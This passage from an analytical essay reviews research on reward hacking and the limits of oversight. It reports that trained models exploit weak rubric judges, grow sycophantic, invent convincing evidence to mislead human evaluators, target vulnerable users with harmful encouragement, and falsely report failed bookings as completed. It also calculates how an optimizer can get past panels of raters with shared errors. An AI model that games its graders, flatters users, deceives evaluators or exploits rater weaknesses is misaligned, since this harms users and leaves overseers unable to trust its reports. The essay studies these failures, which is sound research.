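*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found clear growth in exploitation, though it still looks like selection of existing mistakes. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using rubrics to grade its answers. Each rubric is a weighted checklist for one question, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each item. The judge was either weak (GPT-4o mini) or strong (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies, not used in training, served as a reference panel.

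Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of checklist items newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. The table gives that share, weighted by the items' importance.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise can be partly explained without the model getting better at fooling the judge. Once the model has made most of the real improvements it can, a larger share of any new credit will be mistaken. But training with the weak judge also eventually made the model worse. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

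Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited items by the reason for the judge's error. In 36 per cent, the item had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the answer did not state, and in 29 per cent it accepted a loose match in topic or concept. These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Training produced, in their words, "more of the same". However, the categories are broad and describe the judge's errors, so a new exploit by the model could easily fall into an existing category. Each setting also had only one training run.

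Problems remained even with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of medical questions when it compared answers using the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged overall quality without them. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized errors or padding, so the model wrote longer answers with more false claims. A better verifier wouldn't close this gap, because the fault is in the rubrics and it would only apply them more accurately.

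### What might explain the difference

The experiments differ in too many ways at once to isolate a cause.

| Study | Optimizer | Where one exploit works | Growth | Evidence about the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | 1–1.5B models, up to 800 steps | Mostly one problem | None | Same mistakes already present |
| Georgiev and colleagues | Evolving programs, up to millions of tries each | One problem is enough | Not measured | None |
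| Helff and colleagues | Olmo training run | Every puzzle of the type | Yes, from mid-training | No visible gap early on |
| Froger and colleagues | Agent in training | Many search tasks, probably | Yes, no rates given | None |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B–32B models | Many questions | Yes, with the weak judge | Same types of judge error |

Universality, the share of tasks on which one wrong answer passes, fits the training results best. A buggy program for one MBPP problem is useless on the next, while listing the trains works on every puzzle, and a judge that accepts loose matches probably does so on most questions. Li and colleagues showed in their tiny multiplication model that accepting a wrong answer on more tasks can cause it to spread. Nobody has tested this on natural errors in a large language model, so it remains a guess for the studies in the table.

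Universality can't explain AlphaEvolve's exploits, because it worked on single problems. Search budget is the obvious explanation there. GPT-5 mini's results support it, since the same model took more shortcuts on the same puzzles when its reasoning effort increased. Zhang doubled the training steps to 800 and saw no change, but that is still a small search compared with AlphaEvolve's. The form of the score may matter as much. Georgiev and colleagues found that smooth scores sometimes guided the search better than counts of successes. In a problem about touching cylinders, for example, they measured how close each pair came to touching. A smooth score can also guide the search gradually towards a false solution, whereas MBPP programs either pass or fail. No experiment here compares the two kinds of score on the same leaky checker.

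There is little evidence on the effect of model capability. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models and saw about the same growth as at 7 billion. No one has tested whether natural false positives would stay flat in a model much larger than 1.5 billion parameters. Zhang cites a position paper arguing that no fixed reward stays reliable as models become more capable, but measurements would be more useful.

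For task length, Zhang cites a study of coding agents in which the gap between passing the checks and being correct widened by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size. But longer tasks are usually harder too, and difficulty alone could explain much of the widening, because when correct answers are rare, wrong ones make up a larger share of those that pass. Difficulty could also explain much of the shortcut use on the harder train puzzles.

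A fairly inexpensive experiment could distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers could take Zhang's setup and add a flaw that lets one wrong trick pass on 1, 10 or 100 per cent of the problems, while keeping the starting model, number of steps and difficulty fixed. Before training, they would sample the starting model several hundred thousand times to see whether it already used the trick. They could then repeat the runs with a larger model, and with a score that gives partial credit.

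## How models exploit human raters

The fourth premise was that varied human raters give an optimizer no single target. Whether this is true depends on what kinds of mistakes people make and how much of each kind remains by the time the optimizer can exploit it.

### Three kinds of rater error

An individual lapse is one person's mistake at one moment, for reasons that have little to do with the output, as when a warehouse dispatcher looks away just as a bad route comes up. A shared error is a mistake that many raters make on the same output, as when three dispatchers miss a crouching worker because they all watch the same camera. Other weaknesses are peculiar to a few raters, and a model can exploit them if it can identify those raters. For example, if one dispatcher approves anything marked urgent, a planner with access to the shift schedule can submit its worst routes during that dispatcher's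 shifts.

Lapses come closest to random error. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a dataset in which each person labelled 200 images in a row. Accuracy averaged 94.9 per cent, but some people's accuracy changed considerably during the session. One person improved over the first images, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then got worse and partly recovered. If the timing of a lapse doesn't depend on the output, a policy can't learn to cause it. Such lapses mostly weaken the training signal, much as the random flips did in Plesner and colleagues' experiments.

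### Ratings, and the reward model fitted to them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, how people with limited time rate it, and the reward used in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that reward usually comes from a reward model fitted to past ratings, because asking people to rate every output would cost too much.

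Fitting a reward model to many ratings mostly averages out lapses and dilutes one unusual rater's tastes. It does not reduce errors that raters share, and the reward model adds mistakes of its own. The fitted model is a fixed target, so the first three premises apply to it.

Some exploits of a reward model produce outputs that any person would immediately reject, which limits the harm. Exploits that also work on people are worse, but training can produce them only if the reward model has learned a human weakness.

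### When a taste for agreement grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization makes a shared error more common. Their case is agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed. They start from the same idealized account of training as before, with reward *r*, penalty strength β and a weight *w* = exp(*r*/β) on each of the starting model's answers. Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Training then changes the rate of agreement by

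Cov(*A*, *w*) / E[*w*]

where the covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's answers to that prompt. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger weights. If a share *p* of the starting answers agree, and the average weights are *m*₁ for agreeing answers and *m*₀ for correcting ones, the change is

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) / [*p* *m*₁ + (1 − *p*) *m*₀]

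Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60 per cent of the time. The usual reward model, Bradley–Terry, converts this into a reward difference equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose also that the starting model agrees in 20 per cent of its answers, and that all agreeing answers have the same reward, as do all correcting ones. The table shows what happens as the penalty weakens.

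| Penalty β | Weight of an agreeing answer relative to a correcting one | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 94% |

Training turns a mild preference among the raters into something the model does almost every time. If the raters had instead preferred the correction 60 per cent of the time, the model trained with the weakest penalty in the table would have agreed only 0.4 per cent of the time.

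Hiring more raters doesn't help. A hundred comparisons measure the 60 per cent to within about 10 points and ten thousand to within about 1, but either way the reward model learns that people prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues' analysis assumes unlimited data, and the bias is still there. (Majority votes would make it worse: if 101 raters each had an independent 60 per cent chance of choosing the agreeing answer, the majority would choose it about 98 per cent of the time.)

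Recruiting raters with different opinions may not help either, because the bias is towards whatever the user believes and can appear on prompts from both sides of a dispute. Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for it. Raters may find the supportive answer kinder even when they don't share the belief, in which case a politically balanced panel would still have the bias. Or raters may reward answers that match their own beliefs, in which case variety should help, since not everyone holds the same misconception. The researchers also conjecture that training makes models more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they didn't test this.

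The direction of the effect depends on the average log-odds over pairs of answers, not on how many pairs favour agreement. A few cases that raters strongly reject can therefore outweigh many they mildly like. If raters choose the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 95 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average is slightly negative and gentle optimization favours correction. Under strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse the direction again. The theory describes how training amplifies behaviour the starting model already shows, not how it discovers new behaviour. If the starting model almost never agrees with a false belief, *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and there is little for training to amplify.

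Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, and correction did on the rest. When they then picked the highest-scoring of several answers from an ordinary model, agreement rose with the number of samples on the questions where it had scored higher and fell on the others. The experiment tested only reward models, so it can't show how much of the bias came from the human raters.

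### How widely people share the preference

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned about 400 participants to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, and two had instructions to be agreeable, either mildly or strongly. On a benchmark where a user keeps pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the default 59.6 per cent and the strongly agreeable one 8.7 per cent.

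Participants discussed policy questions with their assistant or asked it for feedback on emails. They rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the default and the two agreeable versions. But they didn't rate either agreeable version significantly above the default, so people may punish contradiction without rewarding extra flattery. Their tasks were about opinions and style, and nobody checked whether they would have approved the factual errors that the benchmark counted.

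A preference for sycophancy is common but far from universal. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6 per cent. They tended to say that it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A group like this would disagree about many individual answers, but a reward model fitted to its choices would still lean towards sycophancy because it would learn the group's average preference.

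Feedback from ordinary use shows a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to flag conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort users' beliefs or take over their decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Severe cases were rare, and the classifier measured potential rather than actual harm. The researchers acknowledge that the result may also reflect users' real wish to defer to the assistant.

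### Raters under the same strain

Working conditions could also cause raters to share errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that paid raters under prolonged stress may start to prefer different answers, perhaps ones that offer immediate emotional validation. They distinguish two ways this could damage the data. First, stress could persistently shift what raters prefer. If raters make half their choices under strain, and pick the more soothing answer 70 per cent of the time when strained and 45 per cent otherwise, they pick it 57.5 per cent of the time overall. It therefore wins even if each rater's strain is independent of everyone else's. Second, a deadline or a run of disturbing material could affect everyone at once, which would correlate their ratings and make a large number of them only as informative as a few independent ones.

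Nobody has measured this in preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they note most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers. The records needed to settle it, such as what a rater had seen earlier and how long the rater had been working that shift, are usually missing or private.

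A small study of fatigue suggests that tired people don't necessarily make the same mistakes. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. As they worked, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Agreement between the three fell most steeply in the late batches where long runs became common. If fatigue had pushed them all towards the same wrong labels, agreement should have held up. This is only a hint, because the study had just three people and labelling sentiment is a different task from rating a model's outputs.

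### People who became worse at spotting errors

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how models mislead human raters. In one task, a model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and giving an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for contest-style problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more for correct judgements. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, judged the answers, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs.

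Wen and colleagues trained their models with substitutes for live human ratings. For the questions, they used two reward models in separate runs. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments from the same task, and the other on users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model for them. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly run a couple of simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 against 0.63).

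| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed, while approval rose by 6 to 14 points. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but still passed the evaluators' own tests. The error rate rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. On programs, evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they hadn't stopped trying. Most of them seem to have had the same weaknesses as the training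 reward.

How far this carries over to ordinary training is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passage. The policy received only the opening of the passage, and by their estimate 86 to 88 per cent of these shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. When the policy lacks the information to answer and the reward model can't check the answer, training can teach the policy little except how to sound right.

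They reran the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, full passages and revised prompts. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. In another run, they kept the newer model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model, as in the original experiment. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking still didn't appear. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the other two setups. About a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were also missing their endings, though they think this is less likely to explain most of the effect. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward models by design, since people short of time can't check a long passage either.

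Both sides could be partly right. The original experiment shows what can happen when neither the policy nor the judge can find the truth, and the rerun shows that honest answers can win when the truth is within reach. This fits the earlier arithmetic, where a gap matters most on tasks so hard that correct outputs are rare. In related work, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent and also made empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims more common. It did not test whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

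### Raters the model can identify

A policy that must satisfy everyone should gain little from exploiting a weakness that only a few people have. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such a policy can still exploit the weakness when it can tell people apart.

In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as returning to a drug. Most rewarded sound advice, but a vulnerable minority rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Each conversation included a description of the user that suggested either independence or a tendency to depend on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while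 giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even without being told outright that these users were gullible.

Suppose 98% of users prefer sound advice, the other 2% are vulnerable and prefer encouragement, and each user rates the kind of answer they prefer 1 and the other kind 0. Giving everyone sound advice gets an average rating of 0.98, and giving everyone encouragement gets 0.02. Giving encouragement only to the vulnerable users and sound advice to the rest gets 1.00. If the model couldn't tell the users apart, it would do best to give everyone sound advice, and the vulnerable users would be safe because they were outnumbered.

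Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users from the original. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model had mixed results. In a booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that a failed booking had gone through, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Real people may not behave like the simulated users. Language models played the users and wrote their descriptions, so the signs of vulnerability may have been unusually clear and the reward for exploiting it unusually consistent. A real user may show subtler signs, and may reward encouragement one day and resent it the next. Williams and colleagues argue, plausibly, that their result requires only a small fraction of real users to give feedback that rewards exploitation, but the model must also be able to recognize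 those users.

Paid raters are harder to target. The model usually has no information about who will judge an answer, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can only learn tricks that work on average across all of them. A rater who talks with the model before judging it is an exception, because the conversation can reveal who they are. For the fourth premise, it therefore matters whether the model has information about who is judging, as well as how much the raters vary. When thousands of different users each judge their own conversation, the model may be able to target each of them separately.

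### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI ran into a shared error of this sort in a real product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't measure how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't establish that the ratings alone were responsible.

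Before releasing the update, OpenAI tried the new model with a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. No formal test measured sycophancy, and the other test results looked good, so OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Two days after releasing an update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI changed the model's instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, a highly varied set of raters, but adding their ratings to the reward probably made the model worse. Human judgement also exposed the problem, first through a few experts who had a different idea of what to look for and then through feedback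 from wider use.

### Whether people learn the trick

A person, unlike an answer key, can notice a trick and stop falling for it. In posts collected for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users described losing faith in the model's praise once they realized it would endorse any position. Others valued the validation and wanted to keep it. In the experiment with three assistants, comparing them side by side didn't put most people off the sycophantic one.

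Whether people learn from their mistakes seems to depend on whether they experience the consequences. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which people sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and they often expressed regret in the same conversation. In about 50 other cases, people had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them kept believing them. People who send an awkward message soon get a reply, but they may never encounter anything that corrects a false belief.

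Paid raters may be in an even worse position, because they seldom find out how an answer they approved turned out. No published study seems to have followed them long enough to see whether they learn to recognize a trick. Even if they do, their new judgement affects the policy only after developers collect new ratings and refit the reward model.

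## How much protection varied raters give

The fourth premise looks strongest when several people judge each output directly, with no fitted reward model between them and the planner. A simple model shows how much protection this gives and how much that protection depends on the people making different mistakes.

### Three raters at once

Suppose a planner proposes wrong outputs one at a time, choosing each independently at random. If a fixed checker accepts 0.1 per cent of them, the planner needs about a thousand tries on average to get one accepted.

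Three people could replace the checker, with all three required to approve an output. If each person also accepts 0.1 per cent of wrong outputs and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three approve a wrong output is 0.001³, or one in a billion. If the planner learns only whether the whole panel approved, it needs about a billion tries to get a wrong output accepted.

Suppose instead that one wrong output in 100,000 has a feature that fools all three people. Each person still accepts 0.1 per cent of wrong outputs in total, so auditing any one of them would reveal no change. But the panel now approves about one wrong output in 100,000, so the planner needs only about 100,000 tries. The shared error makes up 1 per cent of each person's mistakes but accounts for 9,999 in 10,000 of the wrong outputs that all three approve.

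Unanimity also blocks good work. The table adds the assumption that each person wrongly rejects one correct output in ten, independently of the others.

| Who must approve | Tries needed, independent errors | Tries needed, with the shared error | Correct outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Two of three | 334,000 | 77,000 | 97% |
| All three | 1 billion | 100,000 | 73% |

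When raters' errors are independent, a panel that must be unanimous is about 3,000 times as hard to fool as one that decides by majority, but with the shared error it is only slightly harder to fool. In both cases, the unanimous panel rejects many more correct outputs.

The figure of a billion tries also assumes that the planner gets no partial feedback. If it sees each person's verdict and can combine several tricks in one output, it can search separately for a trick that works on each person. That takes about 1,000 tries per person, or 3,000 for all three. An essay could flatter one rater and invent a source to satisfy another, although some tricks would interfere with each other.

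A panel of the same three people is also a fixed target. If they repeat their mistakes, an output that fooled them once will fool them again, so the panel delays the planner's first success but doesn't stop it from exploiting the same weakness afterwards.

### The same average with a different spread

If nothing searches for errors, shared errors do no more harm on average than independent ones. Suppose two companies each send the same faulty plan to 100 warehouses. One company uses the same checker at every warehouse, and that checker has a 1 per cent chance of accepting the plan. The other has a different dispatcher at each warehouse, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of accepting it. The expected number of failures is one in both companies.

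The spread of failures is very different. The company with the common checker has no failures 99% of the time and a hundred failures 1% of the time. The company with dispatchers has no failures about 37% of the time and more than five only about 0.05% of the time.

The planner could instead try one faulty plan after another at a single warehouse until one passes, then send that plan to every warehouse. The error rates are still equal, so the search takes about 100 tries in either company. The common checker then accepts the plan at all 100 warehouses, causing about 100 failures. In the company with dispatchers, the plan gets past the dispatcher it was tried on and, on average, one of the other 99, causing about two failures.

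The planner could still fool every dispatcher by searching separately at each warehouse, which would take about 10,000 tries. That is about a hundred times as many as it would need if the dispatchers all judged alike, but a planner that can submit plans freely might well be able to make that many.

### One rater at a time

Having three people judge every output is expensive. Under rotation, one rater drawn at random judges each output instead. Rotation doesn't slow a planner that needs only one success, because a random wrong output still has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing, but it can change what a model learns.

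An exploit that always fools one rater in a pool of ten, and never the others, earns a reward 10 per cent of the time. If the model's honest attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, the exploit earns less than the average answer, so training makes it rarer. On a harder task, where honest attempts succeed only 2 per cent of the time, the exploit earns five times as much as honest work, so training makes it more common. The pool would need more than 50 raters, with still only one fooled, to push the exploit's reward below 2 per cent.

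This comparison shows only which way training pushes the model at first. Egashira and colleagues' half-reliable trigger word also earned more reward than an honest attempt at first, but neither model learned to use it, probably because both could soon earn more by doing the arithmetic. If a model can't learn to do a task honestly, it has no better option to switch to.

The protection from varied raters also depends on rejections being final. If a planner can resubmit a rejected output to a newly drawn rater, an exploit that fools one rater in ten will be accepted after ten submissions on average.

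Developers could combine rotation with voting by drawing three raters from the pool for each output. The table gives the chance that an exploit passes, depending on how many of the ten raters it fools.

| Raters it fools | One rater drawn | Majority of three drawn | All three drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 18% | 1% |
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% | 8% |
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 82% | 29% |
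| 9 of 10 | 90% | 100% | 70% |

A majority vote makes minority weaknesses less profitable and majority weaknesses, perhaps including a taste for sycophancy, more profitable.

These figures assume that the model has no information about which rater will judge its work. If it can identify the rater, it can use the exploit only on the one in ten who falls for it and work honestly for the other nine. Its average reward then rises to 64 per cent if honest work succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and to nearly 12 per cent if honest work succeeds 2 per cent of the time. The exploit receives full reward whenever the model uses it, so training doesn't suppress it, as Williams and colleagues found with simulated vulnerable users. A model with a separate exploit for each rater would be rewarded every time.

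### Programs that were supposed to fail independently

Software engineers have relied on the same assumption of independence. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to one specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. If the programs fail independently, the vote should be right far more often than any single program. The classic test of this assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), compared 27 programs that students had written separately.

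The students, at universities in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and the average was about 700 failures in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and if they had failed independently, we would expect about 126. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed all of the same 323. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely never have failed on the same test.

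The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson don't think the specification caused these faults. Attending different universities didn't prevent them, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

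About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch the faults peculiar to one program but miss those that come from typical human misconceptions. If so, screening raters with a test could similarly remove careless people but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes, including whoever wrote the test.

Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one short program, and they didn't conclude that voting is useless. Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the work, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

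In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment forty years later with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 screening tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the agents calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Programs from different agent systems, written in different languages, often failed on exactly the same tests.

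Majority voting still cut failures by a factor of three, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been below one. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed, but the worst failed on 419 tests. A planner that gained something from those 419 inputs would reach them much more often than random tests do.

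Testing could hardly confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for a panel of people. *N* tests without a failure put the error rate below about 3/*N*, so it would take around three billion tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to N-version programming in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to assume it.

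### The effective number of raters

A panel whose errors are correlated carries less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose *m* raters judge the same outputs, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The same variance would come from a smaller panel of independent raters, whose size is

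*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

This is the effective number of raters. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, and Xin used it for errors within a group of answers. The effective number equals *m* when ρ is 0 and falls to 1 when ρ is 1. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most five independent raters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed the general problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low".

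In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models gave 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

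The other results fit that low number. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs, barely better than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. More complicated ways of combining the votes closed very little of that gap.

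A panel of ten AI judges did somewhat better in Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. It consisted of five fairly small open models, each with two styles of prompt, and the judges chose the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.206, and the paper gives an effective number of 3.51. (The rounded correlation gives 3.50.)

A panel equivalent to fewer independent judges can still be more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also tested three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges. But their majority vote was right on 93 per cent of 400 comparisons, while the vote of the ten open-model judges was right on 60 per cent, with ties counted as wrong. The frontier models made fewer mistakes but had a larger share of them in common. *Correlated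 Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

The implied effective number of independent judges can rise even as the panel's majority decisions get worse. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues relabelled up to a fifth of the comparisons so that judges biased by the order of the responses made the majority wrong on nearly all of them. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

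The average correlation between raters can be low even when a shared error makes it much easier for a strong optimizer to fool all of them. In the three-person example above, the shared error that cut the search from a billion tries to 100,000 produces a correlation of only about 0.01, so by the formula the three people are still worth 2.94 independent raters. That effective number describes how reliable the panel's average is on ordinary outputs. A planner needs only one kind of output that every rater gets wrong, and such outputs can be far too rare to change the average correlation much.

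### Comparable measurements on people

The human labels in Kohli's data allow a rough comparison with AI judges on the same task. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pool of 100 and calculated how many independent raters they were equivalent to. The table's correlations for people come from putting those figures into the formula.

| Data set | Correlation, nine AI judges | Effective number | Correlation, ten human labels | Effective number |
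|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 0.08 | 5.79 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 0.12 | 4.78 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 0.16 | 4.03 |

People appear far more independent than the models, but the comparison favours people. It treats the majority answer among the annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people make counts as correct, and a model that avoids it counts as wrong. The comparison therefore misses the shared errors that a human panel would fail to catch. It also treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it can't show whether two particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

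Forecasting avoids the problem with the answer key because events settle who was right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three language models 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, taken from a 2014 study. Ten people in that range would be equivalent to between 2.7 and 5.3 independent forecasters, which is more than ten models with the correlation Spiro found would be. Forecasters on such sites choose to take part and care about their record, so they may not resemble paid raters.

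Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to convert into a correlation. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), averaging scores from more human raters brought the result much closer to the whole group's average, while averaging several AI judges helped only a little. The authors suspect that AI judges are less independent than people. But the group's average was again the standard, so this result, like Kohli's, can't reveal errors that the whole group shares. A 2003 analysis by Sirovich, whose abstract appears in *Linear Algebra and the Supreme Court*, found that the nine US justices voted as if they were 4.68 "ideal" ones. That calculation measures how much the votes overlap, with no independent standard of who was right, and the justices discuss cases with one another.

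Discussion may reduce the value of having several raters. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked language models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent ones, because the model made nearly the same error on a question every time. After three rounds of debate, the answers within a team differed much less, but their shared error had hardly changed. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite a 2011 experiment in which people who saw one another's estimates also converged without becoming more accurate. Agreement among raters who confer before they vote may therefore be weaker evidence that the output is correct.

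None of these studies measured people's errors on outputs from a model trained to win human approval. Such training could make raters' errors more correlated, because it selects for mistakes that many raters make. It could also make each rater so unreliable that a majority vote would fail even if their errors were fully independent.

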